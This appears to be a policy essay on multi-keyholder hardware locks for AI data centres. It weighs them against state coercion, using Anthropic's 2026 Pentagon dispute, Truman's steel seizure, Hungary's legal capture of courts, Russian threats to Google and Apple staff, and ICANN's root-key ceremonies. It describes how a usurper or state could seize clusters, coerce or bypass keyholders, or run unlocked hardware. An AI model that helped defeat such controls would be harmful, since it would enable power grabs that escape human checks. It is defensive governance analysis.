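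No court tested these arguments in Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead. On March 3, Hegseth barred its products from Pentagon contracts under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged the two decisions in separate courts.

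On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, rejected the use of section 3252 and permanently blocked the government from enforcing that designation. She also found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the FASCSA decision. The majority found Hegseth's concern reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in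 theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires before such an order, which the majority called a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent.

The ruling is bad for keyholders in the United States. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, on the majority's reading, a supplier can be a security risk if it might deny or limit a function that the government considers operationally necessary. A keyholder's purpose is to be able to deny a function. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could plausibly refuse to use any data center that depends on outside keyholders. That would give an operator that wanted military contracts a reason to remove the locks, though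 it would not force a keyholder to sign.

The courts also disagreed about what had provoked the Pentagon. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, whereas the appeals court decided that the Pentagon had issued the FASCSA order because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. A keyholder that loses business after criticizing the government in public may therefore have a better constitutional claim than one that quietly declines to sign.

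On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). On November 20 the request was still pending, and there was no sign of a settlement. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Also on November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and complained about the company's limits on use.

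Anthropic had held out for nearly nine months, but few keyholders would be as well placed. Investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, so it could afford to lose a $200 million contract. A university or a small auditing firm might not survive a comparable loss. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. In February, all of Anthropic's AI peers had supplied their technology to a new internal military network, while Anthropic had not. A government facing a 5-of-9 rule could likewise turn to the five most willing keyholders.

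### Pressure on Nvidia's board

The supply-chain label punished Anthropic's business without ordering the company to do anything. In November 2026, officials reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act to put similar indirect pressure on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal. Trump repeatedly called for his return and phoned in to a board meeting to press for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. The board reinstated Huang on November 23.

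The *Washington Post* then reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed the act as leverage over the board. The *Post* relied on three unnamed sources, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The act offers no clear way to install a chief executive, but one of the sources, an administration official, said the government could instead "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects", which could have reduced its profit.

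It is unclear whether anyone raised this idea with Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking told the *Post* that the directors did not see the discussions as a threat. An unnamed Pentagon official said that the conversations "never happened", according to Cook's *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment. Even if the *Post*'s account is right, it shows only that officials considered the tactic. Trump's appeals and a falling share price could be enough to explain the board's decision.

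The tactic could still work against a keyholder. Suppose a chip company earns $1 million a year as a keyholder and $2 billion a year in profit from sales that the host state can disrupt. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of that profit for a year is an expected loss of $2 million, twice the company's keyholder fee. These figures are invented, but a large technology company would probably also earn far less as a keyholder than it could lose elsewhere.

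Pressure on the business also avoids most of a keyholder's legal defenses. Britain's exemption for signing keys and the objections to a Title I order apply only when the state demands a key or a signature. If the state orders chips for the army and an official hints that a signature would make the order smaller, a court may see only an ordinary military purchase. The other keyholders may not notice the pressure either. Even without a secrecy order, the company won't want to admit that it traded its approval for better treatment.

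Designers could choose keyholders that have little other business for the state to threaten, such as a foundation created for the purpose. The foundation would need enough money of its own that the state couldn't pressure it through a donor. It would also need engineers who understand large training runs, and many of those engineers work for companies that the state can easily hurt.

### The order to withdraw a model, June 2026

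A state may also want to stop an AI system. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

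CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. It believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. That explanation comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in playing down the danger, and the letter gave no details. Anthropic obeyed but objected to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

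Anthropic complied within hours in June, although it had resisted the Pentagon's demand since February. The legal risk was probably part of the reason. In February the Pentagon was bargaining over a contract, whereas willfully violating export controls is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Anthropic also accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. Keyholders chosen for their caution may likewise find it easier to obey an order to stop a system than an order to run one.

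A usurper could exploit this by having keyholders refuse to approve jobs on a rival's cluster while he ran his own unlocked hardware. A high threshold would help him, since three refusals block a job under a 7-of-9 rule.

Export controls could extend this power abroad. If three of nine keyholders for a European cluster were American companies and the rule required seven signatures, the US government could stop the cluster by forbidding those three to approve its jobs. Even a narrower order covering only a model's foreign users could have this effect, because a keyholder who approves whole jobs cannot exclude those users and might refuse the entire job, much as Anthropic cut off its American customers.

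Designers could soften the effect by giving everyday services, such as a hospital's diagnostic model, longer licenses than new training runs. An order to withhold approval would then block new training at once but leave the hospital months to find an alternative. The hardware would have to prevent anyone from using the longer license for other work, or a usurper who seized the cluster would also have months to use it.

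## Steel mills in 1952 and Hungary after 2010: seizure and power grabs by lawful order

A government can go beyond pressuring a company through its contracts and take over its data center, claiming legal authority to do so. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, and he gave them back. In Hungary after 2010, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party had enough votes to change the law, and even the constitution, when a court stood in its way. Keyholders who refuse only unlawful orders could have obstructed Truman, but they would have done little to stop Orbán, because his party could make his orders lawful.

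### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

In the spring of 1952, while the United States was fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union announced a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. His reason was that nearly all weapons needed steel.

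Hardly anyone changed jobs when the government seized the steel mills. Sawyer called on the presidents of the seized companies to serve as operating managers for the United States, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Existing managements kept their functions, the companies could go on paying dividends, and the union called off the strike. In a seized data center, the same engineers might likewise keep doing the same work. Permission keys would still work, but if the operating company holds one, the government would have one signature from the first day.

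Truman reported the seizure to Congress on April 9 and again on April 21, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge ordered Sawyer to stop, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and 13, and ruled against the government on June 2, 55 days after the seizure.

Fifty-five days is fast for a constitutional case, but in that time a usurper could put an existing model to work on a great many tasks and copy any decrypted weights. The length of a periodic license therefore matters a lot. If licenses lasted several days, as Petrie suggests, the hardware would have stopped in April unless the keyholders had renewed them. If they lasted three months, the Court could have ruled before the lock had any effect. Even then, a ruling couldn't undo all the harm, because a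 court that can return a building can't recall copies of a model. In the steel case, government lawyers argued that the companies could seek compensation later, and the justices replied that the damage might be impossible to measure.

The Supreme Court voted 6–3, according to the civics website Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the procedure in one statute "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to prevent strikes.

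Truman disagreed with the ruling but returned the mills the same day. The steelworkers then struck for 53 days. The Court had no force of its own, so its ruling depended on the president's willingness to comply. Multi-keyholder control could help if a president refused. If keyholders stopped signing once a court had ruled against the seizure, the seized chips would not run.

### Jackson's three categories

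Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Black's. Jackson had been President Roosevelt's attorney general and had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. Drawing on his experience as a president's legal adviser, he sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had approved them. A president's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the act. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the legality of the act may depend more on circumstances than on legal theory. If he acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had laid down other procedures for dealing with strikes and for acquiring property.

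A keyholder could use the same test to decide whether an order is lawful. It would work best against a president who cites no statute. A well-advised president would cite several to claim that Congress had authorized the seizure, and the keyholder would then have to guess how a court would read them.

### Emergency powers that could reach a data center

Congress has passed many emergency laws, and none of them was written with AI clusters in mind. Besides the Defense Production Act, a president could try at least these:

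| Power | What has to come first | What it allows | Main limit for a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) | A declared national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Block, regulate or compel dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" | The president can confiscate property for good only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign parties involved in it |
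| 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | A proclamation of war or a threat of war | Close, use or control "any facility or station for wire communication", with compensation | The power covers communication, and may not cover computing. It ends within six months of the end of the war or threat |
| 47 U.S.C. 606(c) | A proclamation of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency | Close or take over radio stations and some devices that emit radio waves | The devices must be usable as navigational aids beyond five miles, which rules out servers |
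| 50 U.S.C. 3816, from the Selective Service Act of 1948 | A company fails to fill an order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for military or atomic use | Take immediate possession of the plant and run it | Computing time may be neither an article nor a material |
| Declaration of Taking Act of 1931 | An agency with legal authority to acquire the land files a declaration in court and deposits the estimated price | Take title to the land at once | The act covers land and buildings more clearly than the servers inside. Congress has to provide the money |

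The two powers over communications are weaker than they first appear. The law defines wire communication to include equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". A president could use this definition to take over a data center's network links, and perhaps a cloud service that mostly stores and forwards messages, but training a model is much harder to describe as incidental to transmission.

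The Selective Service provision, one of the two statutes that Truman chose not to use, is still in force and requires no declared emergency. The Pentagon would first have to place an order, and the company would have to fail to fill it. A lock could cause that failure, because the operator could not deliver if the keyholders refused to approve a military job. The government could then take the building on the ground that the operator had defaulted.

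IEEPA is the most worrying of these laws for multi-keyholder control. Many data centers have foreign investors or lenders, so the required foreign interest is often easy to find. Even without one, a lawyer could argue that a foreign keyholder's right to veto a cluster's use is an interest in the cluster. The act also lets the president "direct and compel" the exercise of any right or power over such property. On an aggressive reading, he could order an American keyholder to sign, and willful disobedience could bring up to 20 years in prison. No court has accepted that reading. In February 2026 the Supreme Court read the act more narrowly than the president did, ruling that it does not authorize him to impose tariffs.

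Congress can end a declared emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of either house.

### Buying a share of the company

A government that owns part of a company may never need to seize it. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) describes how the Pentagon became an investor. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced a $400 million investment for 15% of MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. It then took 10% of Trilogy Metals and 40% of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. In January 2026 it moved beyond raw materials, investing $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business. The Commerce Department had agreed in August 2025 to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

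Press argues that the Pentagon never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely justifications do not hold up. The courts may never settle the dispute, because few people are in a position to sue. In 1952 the owners sued as soon as the government took their mills. But a company that has agreed to sell shares to the government has no reason to sue, and American courts usually turn away taxpayers who object to how the government spends money.

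Most of these stakes are too small to control a company, and the government took no seat on Intel's board. A special share can give the government more control for less money. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, one of the companies Truman had seized, the US government received a "golden share" in June 2025 that lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in a keyholder could include the right to appoint the person who operates the key. The company would then sign willingly, and there would be no order for a court to review. Foundations and universities are less exposed to this than companies because they have no shares to sell.

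### How Orbán's party captured Hungary's checks by law

The political scientist Javier Corrales used the phrase "autocratic legalism" in 2015 to describe how President Hugo Chávez consolidated power in Venezuela. Chávez used the law by having parliament grant him new powers, abused it by changing how officials interpreted existing statutes, and declined to enforce laws that stood in his way. In *Autocratic Legalism*, Scheppele (2018) applies the term to elected leaders who use their mandates to dismantle constitutional checks through legal change, and puts more emphasis than Corrales does on making new law. Under such leaders, a visitor still sees the same institutions and no tanks in the streets. Scheppele's main case is Hungary.

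Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats in 2010 with 53% of the vote. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and a two-thirds vote there was enough to amend the constitution. Fidesz changed the nomination rules for the constitutional court so that it could nominate judges without the opposition's agreement, and later enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Scheppele notes that the party still took three years to capture the court.

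Meanwhile, Fidesz found ways around the court's rulings. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance payments. Within weeks parliament took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws and passed the tax again. In 2013 parliament wrote into the constitution several rules the court had rejected, and barred the court from reviewing the substance of amendments.

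Fidesz gained control of the ordinary courts by lowering the judges' retirement age to 62. Because the most senior judges ran the courts, the forced retirements opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The EU's top court found the change unlawful in 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticized the government's plans for the judiciary. Fidesz replaced his court with a renamed one and ended his term early, on the last day of 2011. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression, according to East Journal's *UNGHERIA*, but by then his successor had held the job for more than four years.

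Laws passed in 2010 also created a new Media Council to license and fine broadcasters. Parliament elected its members by a two-thirds majority for nine-year terms, and all of them were Fidesz nominees. Klubrádió, a station critical of Orbán, lost its frequency in February 2021 after the council refused to renew its license because of repeated breaches of reporting rules. The council could take the station off the air by letting its license run out, without banning its journalism. A captured group of keyholders could shut down an opponent's data center in the same way, by letting its license expire.

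From March 2020 Hungary's government could rule by decree, first because of the pandemic. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to make a war in a neighboring country grounds for an emergency, and Orbán promptly declared one over the war in Ukraine. According to Interia's *Koniec po siedmiu latach*, parliament then extended the emergency every six months, the decrees came to cover matters unrelated to it, and some were kept secret. *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that the government issued more than 170 decrees connected with the war. A keyholder who checked whether each decree had a legal basis would have found that it did.

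### The election of April 2026 and its aftermath

On April 12, 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. Scheppele had warned that voters would find leaders like Orbán impossible to remove once the constitutional system was gone, though she allowed that some of these countries might recover. Orbán's defeat shows that legal capture is not always permanent. It is less clear that voters could remove a leader if AI had replaced the officials and soldiers that leader needs.

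Magyar inherited the electoral system that had helped Orbán, and it helped him too. Tisza turned 54% of the vote into 70% of the seats, almost the same conversion as Fidesz achieved in 2022 (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). This gave Tisza the two-thirds majority it needed to rewrite the constitution alone.

In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which rules out Orbán. On July 13 it passed a larger amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the previous parliament had elected in 2024, and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. OSW's *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026) reports that the age limit removed four of the 15 judges,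 including the court's president. The amendment also restored the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In August parliament elected Baka president of Hungary, and on September 15 it chose five new constitutional judges whom local analysts consider independent, according to Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes de la Corte* (2026).

Human Rights Watch supported undoing the damage but criticized the method. The government allowed five days for public comment, and it changed the constitution to remove the president although an impeachment procedure already existed. The organization compared the new retirement age with the one Fidesz had used in 2011. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, called the removals perilous but necessary. Baka, who had lost an office to a change in the law, thought Magyar's approach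 was justified if it made a new constitutional order possible.

That new order does not exist yet. Hungary began drafting a replacement constitution in September and plans a referendum for the summer of 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar begins new Hungarian Constitution* (2026). In November the European Commission still had concerns about corruption safeguards and judicial oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

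### A president signs his own removal

Sulyok's last act in office closely parallels what a keyholder might face. The amendment that dismissed him needed his signature. He objected to its content and to how parliament had passed it, and he waited the full five days the law gave him. Cicero's *Péter Magyar festigt seine Macht* (2026) reports that Sulyok signed on July 18 because he saw no legal way to refuse. He said that the democratic rule of law ended with his removal.

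Keyholders who have promised to approve every lawful job would be in the same position. Suppose a government wants to use a cluster to monitor its political opponents, and the keyholders refuse because the law forbids it. Parliament then passes a law that permits the monitoring, and a friendly constitutional court upholds it. To keep their promise, the keyholders would now have to approve the same job.

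The chips offer one protection that Hungary's institutions lacked. When parliament changed the rules for appointing judges, the new judges took their seats and the old ones lost their power. A law that replaces the keyholders does not change the list of public keys stored in the hardware. In a well-designed system, the chips accept new keys only after enough of the existing keyholders sign an update, so the government would need the old keyholders to approve their own removal. They could refuse, which Sulyok felt he could not do, but only if they had promised more than to obey the law. Designers should therefore require more signatures to replace a keyholder than to approve an ordinary job.

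### Could a legislature or court hold a key?

One proposed remedy is to require a signature from the legislature or a court for the largest compute jobs. This would have helped in 1952, when Congress's silence left Truman in possession of the steel mills. Congress in effect held a stop key that it never used. If its permission had been required, the same silence would have kept the mills closed.

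In Hungary, a key held by the legislature would have given no protection from the first day, because Fidesz controlled parliament. A key held by the constitutional court might have worked for about three years. The opposition could hold the legislature's key instead. That would guard better against a ruling party with a large majority, but it would also let a losing party stop useful work to embarrass the winners.

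American institutions would resist for longer, since one party rarely controls the presidency, both houses of Congress and the courts at once, and amending the Constitution is very difficult. But Huq and Ginsburg (2018) consider US constitutional safeguards against gradual democratic decline weak, and think democracy's near-term survival there depends more on political leaders and popular resistance. Federal courts might also be unable to review training runs as a routine service, because they decide actual disputes and do not give advice. However, judges do approve search warrants with only the government present, and a similar procedure might work for compute jobs.

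President Baka told parliament that the constitutional court's independence must not depend on the self-restraint of whoever holds the majority, according to Népszava's *Baka András*. He had still signed the law he was commenting on, because he did not want to delay it and thought the missing guarantees belonged in the future constitution.

### Limits that a majority cannot change

Designers could instead fix some limits in advance and tell keyholders to apply them whatever a later statute permits. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A keyholder's charter might rule out training a model to obey one named person, or using the cluster to track political opponents.

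Such limits would have given Hungarian keyholders a clear reason to refuse even after parliament changed the law, but they would not have made the refusal lawful, and parliament could still have fined or jailed the keyholders. Fixed limits therefore protect best when enough of the signatures come from people outside parliament's reach. They also depend on an honest description of the job, since the government could call the monitoring system a study of public opinion.

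Limits that nobody can change will eventually block something sensible, so a delay is more flexible. Sweden's parliament has to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, and a scheme's rules could likewise require a general election before any change to them is recognized. Such a requirement would have made Fidesz wait from 2010 to 2014, which is longer than the constitutional court remained a check on it. It would not have stopped Fidesz, which won again in 2014 under election rules it had rewritten itself and kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote.

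### Leaving it to the keyholders' judgment

Keyholders could also decide for themselves whether a government has gone too far, whatever the law says. Only this one of the three remedies addresses autocratic legalism directly, but it requires them to make a difficult judgment. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of Forethought, points out that a head of state who removes checks one at a time may never reach a moment when everyone agrees that a coup has happened. Each of Orbán's laws resembled something a respectable democracy had done.

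The events of 2026 make the task look even harder. Orbán and Magyar both used a two-thirds majority to remove judges through a retirement age. Most supporters of the rule of law see Orbán's move as capture, and many see Magyar's as repair. A keyholder could draw that distinction only by considering what each government intended and had inherited, and Fidesz voters would regard that as taking sides.

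Keyholders could leave less room for politics by asking a narrower question, which is whether voters would still be able to remove the government and reverse its decision after the job had run. This follows Scheppele's defense of a self-sustaining democracy, in which people can keep choosing and replacing their leaders. Keyholders would approve a model that forecasts tax revenue but refuse a system for monitoring the opposition, even if a statute allowed it. Some cases would still be hard. The July amendment bars anyone who has sat in parliament for 12 years from standing for election, which according to OSW excludes a significant proportion of Fidesz's current members. A strict keyholder might therefore have refused jobs from a government that was trying to restore democracy.

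### The democratic objection and the reply to it

If keyholders may refuse a lawful job, a handful of people whom voters did not elect and cannot remove can overrule an elected government. The keyholders may be richer or more technical than the public, or foreign, and they may mistake their own politics for the defense of democracy. *Youngstown* does not support them, since Black argued that the elected Congress should decide such matters. If Congress had authorized the seizure by law, the steel companies would probably have lost.

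Hungary's Budget Council had an unelected veto that looks bad. Under Orbán's constitution, the council, staffed by Fidesz appointees, could refuse to approve the budget, which could lead to the dissolution of parliament. OSW explains that this gave Fidesz's appointees considerable leverage over Tisza after Tisza won the election. Tisza abolished the veto. A new government could see keyholders chosen under the previous one in much the same way. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) lists entrenched veto players among the obstacles the new government still faces.

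One reply draws on Scheppele, who argues that democracy has to protect future majorities as well as the one that won the last election. Frustrating voters for a time can be justified if it preserves their ability to change their minds. If an AI could make a government impossible to remove, a veto over its use fits that argument well. The veto also withholds only one unusually dangerous tool, and the government can still legislate, tax and command the army without the keyholders' approval.

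The reply does not justify a general right to refuse, such as blocking a job because the keyholders think the policy unwise, and it weakens the longer a refusal lasts. A scheme would have a stronger claim to obedience if an elected legislature had created it, and if the keyholders served staggered fixed terms and had to publish their reasons. Voters could also make the final decision if a refusal lapsed after the next election unless the new parliament renewed it. That would answer much of the objection, but the government might already have rigged the election, so the keyholders would need some way to refuse to recognize it. Any such power brings back the worry about unelected people overruling voters, and no design removes that worry completely.

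## Threats to individual keyholders: Google and Apple staff in Moscow and the internet's root key

A keyholder that would fight an order in court may still give in when officials threaten one of its employees with prison. In September 2021, Russian officials threatened local staff of Google and Apple, and both companies then removed an app that they had declined to remove for four weeks. Neither was a keyholder, but each ran an app store and so controlled which apps its Russian users could easily install. The case is a good guide to how large firms react when a state threatens their staff. It is less useful for judging what a firm would sign, because the companies could later reverse the removal, whereas a usurper would want approval for a compute job whose results nobody can undo.

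### The ultimatum in Moscow

An app from the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. On August 19, 2021, Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered Apple and Google to disable access to the app in Russia because of its links to Navalny's banned foundation, according to Meduza's *‘We know this stuff is complicated, but’* (2021). The companies left the app up.

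The pressure grew in the week of the parliamentary election, when court bailiffs visited Google's Moscow office, according to Meyer (2021), *Apple and Google’s removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*. On Thursday, September 16, the day before voting began, Roskomnadzor threatened fines, and representatives of Google and Apple attended a meeting of a committee of the upper house of parliament. Apple's representatives told the committee that they technically could not remove the app, according to Belsat's *Google and Apple remove 'Navalny' app related to 'Smart Voting'*. The committee refused to hear Google's manager because he had no certified power of attorney. A lawmaker who was also an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, warned of criminal consequences for people associated with the two companies, according to RFE/RL.

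Officials also delivered the threat in person. Slashdot's *How Putin's Pre-War Moves Against Google and Apple Prepared His Clampdown* quotes a March 2022 *Washington Post* account. Agents came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her she would go to prison unless the app came down within 24 hours. Company officials believed the agents were from the FSB. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, hoping the other guests and hotel security would protect her. The same agents then came to her room and told her the deadline still stood. Within hours, Google and Apple had removed the app from their stores. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience.

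The *Post* relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the events, but other news agencies' sources had described threats of arrest at the time. The app disappeared on September 17, the first of three days of voting and 29 days after Roskomnadzor's order. Google restored it after the election, and Apple did so in 2022, according to 9to5Mac.

The executive in Moscow probably could not have removed the app herself. The threat worked because her colleagues abroad could, and they did not want her to go to prison. A keyholder could therefore keep its key in Zurich, give only its Swiss staff access, and still sign to free an employee jailed in the host state. Both companies gave in on the same day, which is slight evidence against assuming that keyholders yield independently.

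The Russian authorities would have had little trouble identifying which employees to threaten. Soldatov and Borogan, Russian journalists who cover the security services, report that a businessman close to the Kremlin had earlier hired private security officers to spy on Google's director of government affairs in Russia.

### Laws that keep staff within reach

A state can threaten a foreign company's employees only if some of them are in the country. Several governments have passed laws that require internet companies to have local employees. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, calls these "hostage-taking laws", according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms* (2021). Germany had such a law to deal with hate speech, and in 2021 Brazil, India, Pakistan, Poland, Turkey and Vietnam had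 adopted or were considering their own.

From January 2022, Russia's version required foreign sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day to set up a subsidiary or office that could represent them in Russia. Roskomnadzor listed 13 companies, and Global Voices' *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (2022) reports that only Apple and Spotify had fully complied by mid-February. The penalties for the rest were mainly commercial, such as bans on advertising and on receiving payments, though Roskomnadzor could also block a site altogether.

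India made individuals responsible through its 2021 rules, which require a large social media company to appoint a compliance officer, a police contact and a grievance officer, all resident in India (ITLaw.in). Twitter's first grievance officer left after about three weeks. The government then told a court that Twitter had lost its legal immunity for users' posts because it had missed the deadline for these appointments (Fortune, 2021). UN experts objected that the rules exposed individual employees to criminal liability, according to Law.asia's *IT rules put Twitter in the crosshairs*.

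Democracies have jailed company staff too. In 2016, Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice president for Latin America over a refusal to provide WhatsApp data, and he spent 24 hours in jail, according to CEPA, a foreign policy institute.

A host state could refuse to license a data center unless each keyholder keeps a representative in the country. A foreign foundation with no customers there could ignore penalties like Russia's, but it would find it harder to keep all its people away, because keyholders need someone to inspect the cluster now and then to check whether its operator has tampered with the locks. Inspectors with diplomatic immunity would be safer, because the host state could lawfully expel but not imprison them. Normally only governments and international organizations can arrange such immunity, which would favor them as keyholders over universities and companies.

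### The internet's root key

The internet's root key has been under multi-keyholder control since 2010, and its operator publishes the names of the people involved. The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Those signatures form a chain with the root key signing key at the top. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions.

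ICANN stores the root key in hardware security modules, sealed devices that can destroy it if they detect tampering. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that these devices are never connected to a network. ICANN keeps them at two US sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony in which they use the root key to sign the working keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Without these ceremonies, the existing signatures would eventually expire. Domain Incite, a domain industry news site, reported in 2020 that without a ceremony that spring, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July. The arrangement is therefore much like a license that must be renewed periodically, since the system would eventually stop working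 if no one signed new keys.

Each site has seven cryptographic officers, 14 in all, who are volunteers from the internet community. At least three of a site's seven must normally attend a ceremony, because activating a module takes three of seven smart cards. The cards stay at the site, in safe-deposit boxes inside a safe, and each officer carries a metal key to one box. According to Stackscale, opening the box also takes a second key, which the ceremony's administrator holds.

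Another seven people hold recovery shares, and five of them could restore the root key from an encrypted backup if the modules failed. The original seven came from Britain, Burkina Faso, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists at least two of the current seven under the United States. Spreading the shares across countries makes it harder for one government to rebuild a lost key, but it doesn't stop a government that has seized a working module and the cards for it.

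### The ceremonies of February and April 2020

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff at El Segundo found that a faulty lock had cut off access to one of the safes. A certified locksmith had to drill it open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a participant's account, notes that this is the manufacturer's method for such a fault and that the materials and instructions are readily available. The job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days, and the ceremony went ahead on the evening of February 15.

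The pandemic kept the officers from traveling to the next ceremony, in April, so ICANN considered drilling out three deposit boxes to get the cards, according to The Register (2020). Instead, four of the officers sent their keys to ICANN staff, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of three, in case the officers still could not travel in the summer.

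ICANN drilled its own safe openly and with full authority, but a state that occupied the site could hire a locksmith to do the same. It would find the modules and the cards in one building, and ICANN evidently expected cards from drilled boxes to work. The officers' nationalities would make little difference, and the state might need only a few days.

A stolen root key would do less harm than stolen keys to an AI cluster, because the operators of the world's domain name servers choose which root key to trust and could abandon a stolen one, although the change would be disruptive. Someone who seizes a cluster needs only the chips in it to accept a signature. AI keyholders should keep their signing devices far from the cluster, so that capturing the building does not also give the attacker the means to sign.

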